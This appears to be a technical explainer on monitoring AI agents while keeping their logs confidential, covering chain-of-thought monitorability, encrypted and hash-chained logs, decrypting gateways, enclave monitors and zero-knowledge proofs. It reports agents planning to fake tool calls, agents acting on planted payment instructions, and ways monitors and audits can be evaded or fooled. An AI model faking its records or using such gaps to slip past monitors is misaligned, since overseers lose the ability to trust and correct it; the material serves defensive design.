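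Developers can also train on reasoning by accident, though this does not always do much damage. OpenAI graded some models' reasoning by mistake, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's additional concern.

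In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning was more reliable than the record of their actions. Agents that wanted to fake their tool calls planned this in their reasoning and showed little interest in disguising it. METR is not sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on reasoning may have contributed.

Newer models may be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

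Readers don't catch every altered log either. Two of the three models that Dai and colleagues tested missed about half of them. But a monitor can check a false recipient against the mail gateway's own record of where the message went. Reasoning has no such independent record, so although the provider can confirm that the model wrote a sentence, nobody outside the model can confirm that the sentence was the real reason for the action. A monitor can therefore use the reasoning to decide where to look, but should base her verdict on the recipients and amounts, which the mail gateway and the bank can confirm.

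## Giving monitors access while keeping the record confidential from others

The firm often has a duty to protect the recipients and amounts that a monitor needs to see. Even with a MAC, a plain-text log shows them to anyone who can open the file, including the hosting company's staff and an intruder who copies a backup.

### What a readable log exposes

Most logs contain personal data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes an agent that has to check whether a client's order is below a limit. The usual method is to send the agent the amount. The log then stores another copy and becomes a "shadow database" of sensitive values. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what a purpose requires, and this check requires only a yes or no answer.

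Credentials enter the log when a tool takes a password or token as an argument. In *aiAuthZ*, agents refer to each secret by a name, and the gateway substitutes the real value only after approving the call, so a log of the agent's requests contains only the names. A secret can still appear in a result, for example when the agent reads a configuration file. The law firm's log would also expose the instructions the firm wrote for its agent and trade secrets in its clients' contracts.

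A log can reveal the monitor's own rules too. *aiAuthZ* records a reason for every refusal, such as "path_denied:/etc/passwd", and also returns it to the caller. These reasons help an investigator, but anyone who collects enough of them learns what the rules allow and what they block. It would be safer to tell the agent only that its request was refused and keep the reason in a part of the log that only the monitor can read.

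### A gateway that decrypts and encrypts again

A gateway that decrypts TLS traffic lets the monitor read requests that stay encrypted for everyone else on the network. For the payment in entry 5, it would check the payee and amount against its rules and forward the request to the bank only if the rules allow it. It would then record its decision and encrypt the stored arguments.

The harness addresses its tool calls to the gateway, so *aiAuthZ* doesn't need to intercept TLS. It encrypts arguments, results and messages in its database under one master key. A decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for the model calls in its tests.

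Wrong refusals can do more harm than the delay. In a simulated bank, the gateway used a list of known payees and blocked all seven calls that agents made because of planted instructions. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither of the two models had completed an attack without the gateway, so this test gives clearer evidence that the gateway disrupts ordinary work than that it prevents attacks.

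Using a gateway means also trusting whoever runs it, because it holds the readable traffic, the master key and often the credentials. A gateway that intercepts TLS also holds a certificate key, and anyone who stole that key could impersonate any website to the agents. In *Zombie*, Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues count such interception among the "draconian steps" that some administrators take. *Challenges in Network Management of Encrypted Traffic* (2018) argues that inspection should be visible to both ends of a connection and require consent from both. The firm can consent on its agent's behalf, but the bank normally can't tell that a gateway has read the exchange.

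*Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) describes BlindBox, which gives the gateway less access. The gateway searches encrypted traffic for forbidden strings and can decrypt a packet only after finding one. The sender must transmit everything twice, once over ordinary TLS and once in a searchable form, and the largest overhead is encrypting the rules again for each session. This method could catch a known bad address, but not an ordinary address that is wrong for the document being sent.

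### Encrypting the log for the monitor

Stored entries also need protection, so the harness can encrypt each one with authenticated encryption, using a key the monitor also holds. With AES-GCM, a common method, this adds 28 bytes to an entry (a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag) and takes microseconds. The entry's number can stay unencrypted, since the tag covers it too.

A monitor who has this key could also forge entries, as any holder of a MAC key can. The harness should therefore separately seal the encrypted entry with an HMAC or signing key that the monitor does not have. The monitor can then read entries but not forge them, and an auditor who has only the checking key can verify the chain without reading it.

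For several monitors, the harness can encrypt each entry once with a fresh random key and attach a copy of that key encrypted for each monitor. With public-key encryption, the harness needs only the monitors' public keys, so an intruder who takes it over cannot read old entries. The encryption should be post-quantum, because someone could copy the log today and decrypt it once they can break a weaker method. An outside checkpoint would not prevent this, although it can keep old signatures trustworthy.

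### Readable fields beside sealed contents

Few readers need a whole entry. For entry 3, the email to outside counsel, the firm might divide access like this:

| Part of the entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Time, agent, tool and result | Anyone with access to the log |
| Recipient and name of the attachment | The monitor, as soon as the harness writes the entry |
| Text of the email and contents of the attachment | An auditor, if she has a reason to ask |

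Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their Agent Flight Recorder along these lines, with two levels. A small record holds the tool's name, the time and a fingerprint of the full contents, called the payload, and only these records enter the hash chain. When the operator turns on selective disclosure, the recorder encrypts the payloads and stores them separately. It derives the keys with HKDF, a standard method built on HMAC:

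K(t) = HKDF(master secret, batch t)

k(t, i) = HKDF(K(t), event i)

An auditor who is investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. She decrypts each payload, hashes it and checks that the result matches the fingerprint in the chained record. Her keys decrypt only those three payloads, but if a court compels the operator to hand over K(t), whoever receives it can read the whole batch.

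The recorder takes 48 microseconds per event, mostly for the hash chain. Recording structured events without the chain took 6 microseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed five configurations, none of which encrypted payloads, but encrypting a few hundred bytes should add little time.

This division hides too much for live monitoring because the recipient is in the encrypted part. The operator of an agent that sends email should therefore give the monitor a key to the recipient field in advance. Encryption also limits searching. In one test, a text search of a plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of structured fields returned only the relevant one. Those fields are in the payload, so when it is encrypted, only someone with the keys can search them.

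### Fingerprints that outsiders can guess

Replacing a sensitive field with its hash does not always hide it. A hash function has no key, so anyone can hash a guess and compare. If the log contains the SHA-256 hash of an amount below 10,000 euros in cents, there are only a million possibilities, and a laptop can try them all in about a second. Someone with the firm's address book can identify a hashed recipient address the same way.

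In the scheme proposed in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025), agents prove how many messages of each type they have exchanged without showing the messages, but they also publish an unkeyed hash of each message. Messages are at most 64 bytes long and follow a fixed format with eight known types, so an observer can hash every plausible message and look for a match. The paper overlooks this when it argues that the content stays private because nobody can run the hash function backwards.

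A longer payload with unpredictable parts is harder to guess. To protect other payloads, the harness hashes each one together with a salt, a random value of perhaps 32 bytes, and stores the salt inside the encrypted part. Without the salt, an outsider cannot test a guess. An auditor who decrypts the payload also gets the salt and can check the fingerprint as before.

### One ciphertext that opens to two texts

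Authenticated encryption protects against outsiders, but an operator who chooses the keys may be able to cheat with it. In AES-GCM, any ciphertext (encrypted text) decrypts to something under any key, so only the tag can reveal that a key is wrong. AES-GCM computes this tag with the same kind of arithmetic as GMAC. As a simplified example, suppose the tag is 7 times the ciphertext plus 30 under one key, and 5 times the ciphertext plus 40 under another, taking the remainder after division by 101 in both cases. The ciphertext 5 then has the tag 65 under both keys. Someone who knows two real keys can solve the same kind of equation for one 16-byte block and make a single ciphertext and tag that are valid under both.

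The parts of the ciphertext that decrypt to meaningful text under one key usually decrypt to random bytes under the other, so the cheat needs a file format that tolerates junk bytes, as many do. The firm could prepare one encrypted attachment, give a journalist the key that opens it as the client's contract, and later give the auditor a key that opens it as a harmless summary. The attachment would pass the tag check under both keys, and a checkpoint over the encrypted file would be consistent with both versions.

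Committing encryption prevents this by tying each ciphertext to a single key. One way is to derive two values from the key K:

encryption key = HMAC(K, "encrypt")

commitment = HMAC(K, "commit")

The harness stores the 32-byte commitment beside the ciphertext, and the chain covers both. A reader recomputes the commitment from the key she receives and rejects the entry if it differs from the stored one. To cheat, the operator would have to find two keys with the same commitment, which would take about 2^128 computations.

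The Agent Flight Recorder resists this cheat in another way, since its auditor compares the decrypted text with a fingerprint in the chain, and two different texts have different fingerprints. Adding a salt to that fingerprint prevents guessing too:

F(n) = SHA-256(salt(n) ‖ payload(n))

T(n) = HMAC(K, n ‖ readable fields(n) ‖ F(n) ‖ T(n−1))

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A client may ask the firm to delete personal data, or a retention period may end. If the tags cover the full text of each entry, deleting a name makes that entry's tag fail to verify. With the formulas above, the operator can erase the payload and its salt but keep F(n), and every tag still verifies. The auditor can still see that the entry existed and which tool the agent used, but not the erased payload.

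*aiAuthZ* also chains fingerprints instead of contents and logs each erasure. But because every payload is encrypted with the same master key, old backups remain readable to anyone who holds that key. The unsalted fingerprints also remain after an erasure, so someone could still confirm a guess at a short message.

Destroying a key can erase every copy of a payload, including those in backups, if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an event's own key is not enough, because the operator can derive it again from the batch key. The operator can likewise derive the batch key from the master secret, so erasing one client's event would mean saving the keys of all the events the firm wants to keep and then destroying the master secret.

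Giving each client an independent random key avoids this, because deleting that 32-byte key erases everything the log holds about the client in encrypted form. The operator must keep these keys out of ordinary backups, or a deleted key will survive there.

Whether such erasure satisfies the GDPR is unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether someone can link the remaining data to a person. A readable field that names the recipient would clearly be a problem. Erasure also destroys evidence, so the entry that records the erasure should identify who approved it, preferably with a signature from someone outside the team that runs the agent.

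### Monitors inside protected hardware

If an operator is unwilling to show an outside regulator its data or model, the monitor can be a program that runs in an enclave, the protected area of a processor that AEGIS also uses. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it has loaded. Outsiders can then trust the program's verdict without seeing everything it read.

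*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes such a system for regulators who test agents before release. One model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls, and another carries them out. A monitor inside the enclave compares each call with the list and blocks any that differs. It records every call and verdict in a hash chain, and a single attestation covers the last hash. Regulators never receive the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but the record they receive contains the tool calls, so client data in the arguments would need separate encryption.

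In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every call that was not on the list. Judging whether a disclosure broke privacy law was harder because it required a language model. This judge blocked all the unlawful disclosures with two of the three agent models, but only 82% with the third. It also blocked 4 to 10% of lawful disclosures. An exact list of calls is also a poor fit for some agents. The law firm's agent gets the payee and the amount only when it reads the invoice, so a plan written beforehand could not include them.

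KNOX added less than 1% to the agents' running time, on top of the hardware's own overhead, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) report much higher overhead for a safety filter in an Amazon enclave. The enclave, with its encryption and network relays, made filtering and answering 25 to 38% slower. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and the machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one. The attestation proves only that the filter ran. One of the filters they used caught 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study its public code for ways around it.

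*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts a language model in a secure enclave as an auditor. The model examines private files, answers questions about them and signs the answers without releasing the files. A cap on the number of questions limits what a hostile questioner can extract to about 80 bits per session. That protects a contract well, but it is enough to reveal a 16-digit card number, which contains only about 53 bits.

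All these designs require trust in the chip's maker, and the Amazon version also requires trust in the cloud provider. KNOX's guarantees don't cover an attacker with physical access to the machine, and neither do the chip makers'. This is a serious gap when the suspect is an operator who owns the machine. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extract secrets with a device placed between the memory modules and their slots. Both work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way. Fixing this requires new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for it as unrealistic as of 2026.

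*πCreds* (2026) states that extracting the key that signs attestations "completely invalidates attestation guarantees", because whoever holds the key can attest to anything. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors with software alone, so an attacker does not always need physical access. A regulator should therefore prefer enclaves on machines that the operator cannot touch, for example at a cloud company that has no stake in the result.

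### Proofs that hidden traffic obeys a rule

Zero-knowledge proofs can show a monitor that a payment is within a limit without revealing the amount. Suppose the firm's limit is 5000 euros and the agent wants to pay 1200. In Gopalakrishna's system, the agent first publishes a commitment to the amount v:

C = vG + rH

G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, and r is a random number that hides v, much as a salt does. The monitor computes 5000G − C, which is a commitment to 5000 − v. The agent then proves that both v and 5000 − v lie between 0 and about 4.3 billion. For 1200 euros, the two numbers are 1200 and 3800, so the proof succeeds. For 9200 euros, the difference would be negative, and negative numbers in this arithmetic wrap round to values far above the range.

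Proving one such range took 6.2 milliseconds, checking it took 1.0 millisecond, and the proof was 608 bytes. No new party sees the amount, but everyone has to trust whoever sets and signs the rules. If someone broke the elliptic curve that the proof depends on, the amount would remain hidden, but a dishonest agent could prove a false statement.

The proof is about the number in the commitment, which may differ from the number the bank receives. Gopalakrishna calls this the main limitation and proposes tying each proof to an attestation that a known program read the value from its source. So far he has tested this only with a simulated attestation service. An observer can still see when agents request proofs, and a burst of limit checks may reveal that a client is trading.

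Zombie, a system by Zhang and colleagues, applies proofs to ordinary TLS traffic. The client proves to a gateway that the plaintext of an encrypted packet obeys a given rule. Much of the work is proving that the client computed the cipher's key stream correctly, which the client can do while idle because the key stream does not depend on the message. This reduced the delay for checking a website's name to under 300 milliseconds, whereas *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, the earlier work Zombie builds on, reports several seconds to create each proof.

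Searching text for confidential data is still slow, at 1 to 2 milliseconds per byte. A 300-byte email request would take up to 0.6 seconds, but a one-megabyte attachment would take 17 to 33 minutes. The client also needs to know the rules to prove that it follows them, so an agent could look for a harmful action that the rules permit.

Proofs work for limits, lists and text patterns, but not for judgements such as whether an email is appropriate for a client. A language model could make that judgement, but proving that it ran correctly takes minutes per query, according to *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026). Such a proof would also not show that the judgement was right.

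### Choosing between the designs

The most practical choice for the law firm is a gateway that reads tool calls as they happen and a log that encrypts payloads under separate keys and computes its tags over salted fingerprints of those payloads. Enclaves make more sense when an outside regulator has to check an operator that will not disclose its model. Proofs are most useful between organisations that need to confirm a few simple limits.

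| Design | Who can read the contents | Who can forge a record | What a leaked key exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity-only log with HMAC | Anyone who can open the log | Anyone with the HMAC key | The thief can forge entries, but there was no secrecy to lose |
| Decrypting gateway | Whoever runs the gateway | Whoever runs the gateway | The certificate key lets a thief read and change live traffic, and the storage key opens saved payloads |
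| Encryption with the monitor's key | Everyone with that key | The same people, unless the harness adds a separate seal | Every entry under that key, and its integrity too if there is no separate seal |
| Readable fields with encrypted payloads | Anyone for the readable fields, and holders of an entry's key for its payload | Anyone with the sealing key | An entry key opens one payload, and a master key opens all of them |
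| Monitor inside protected hardware | The program in the enclave, and outsiders only what it releases | Anyone who extracts the attestation key, or the chip's maker | The thief can attest to false records |
| Proofs over hidden traffic | The sender and the recipient, while the monitor learns only that the rule holds | Nobody can prove a false statement while the mathematics holds, but a sender can commit to a false value | A session key opens that session, and the key that signs the rules lets a thief loosen them |
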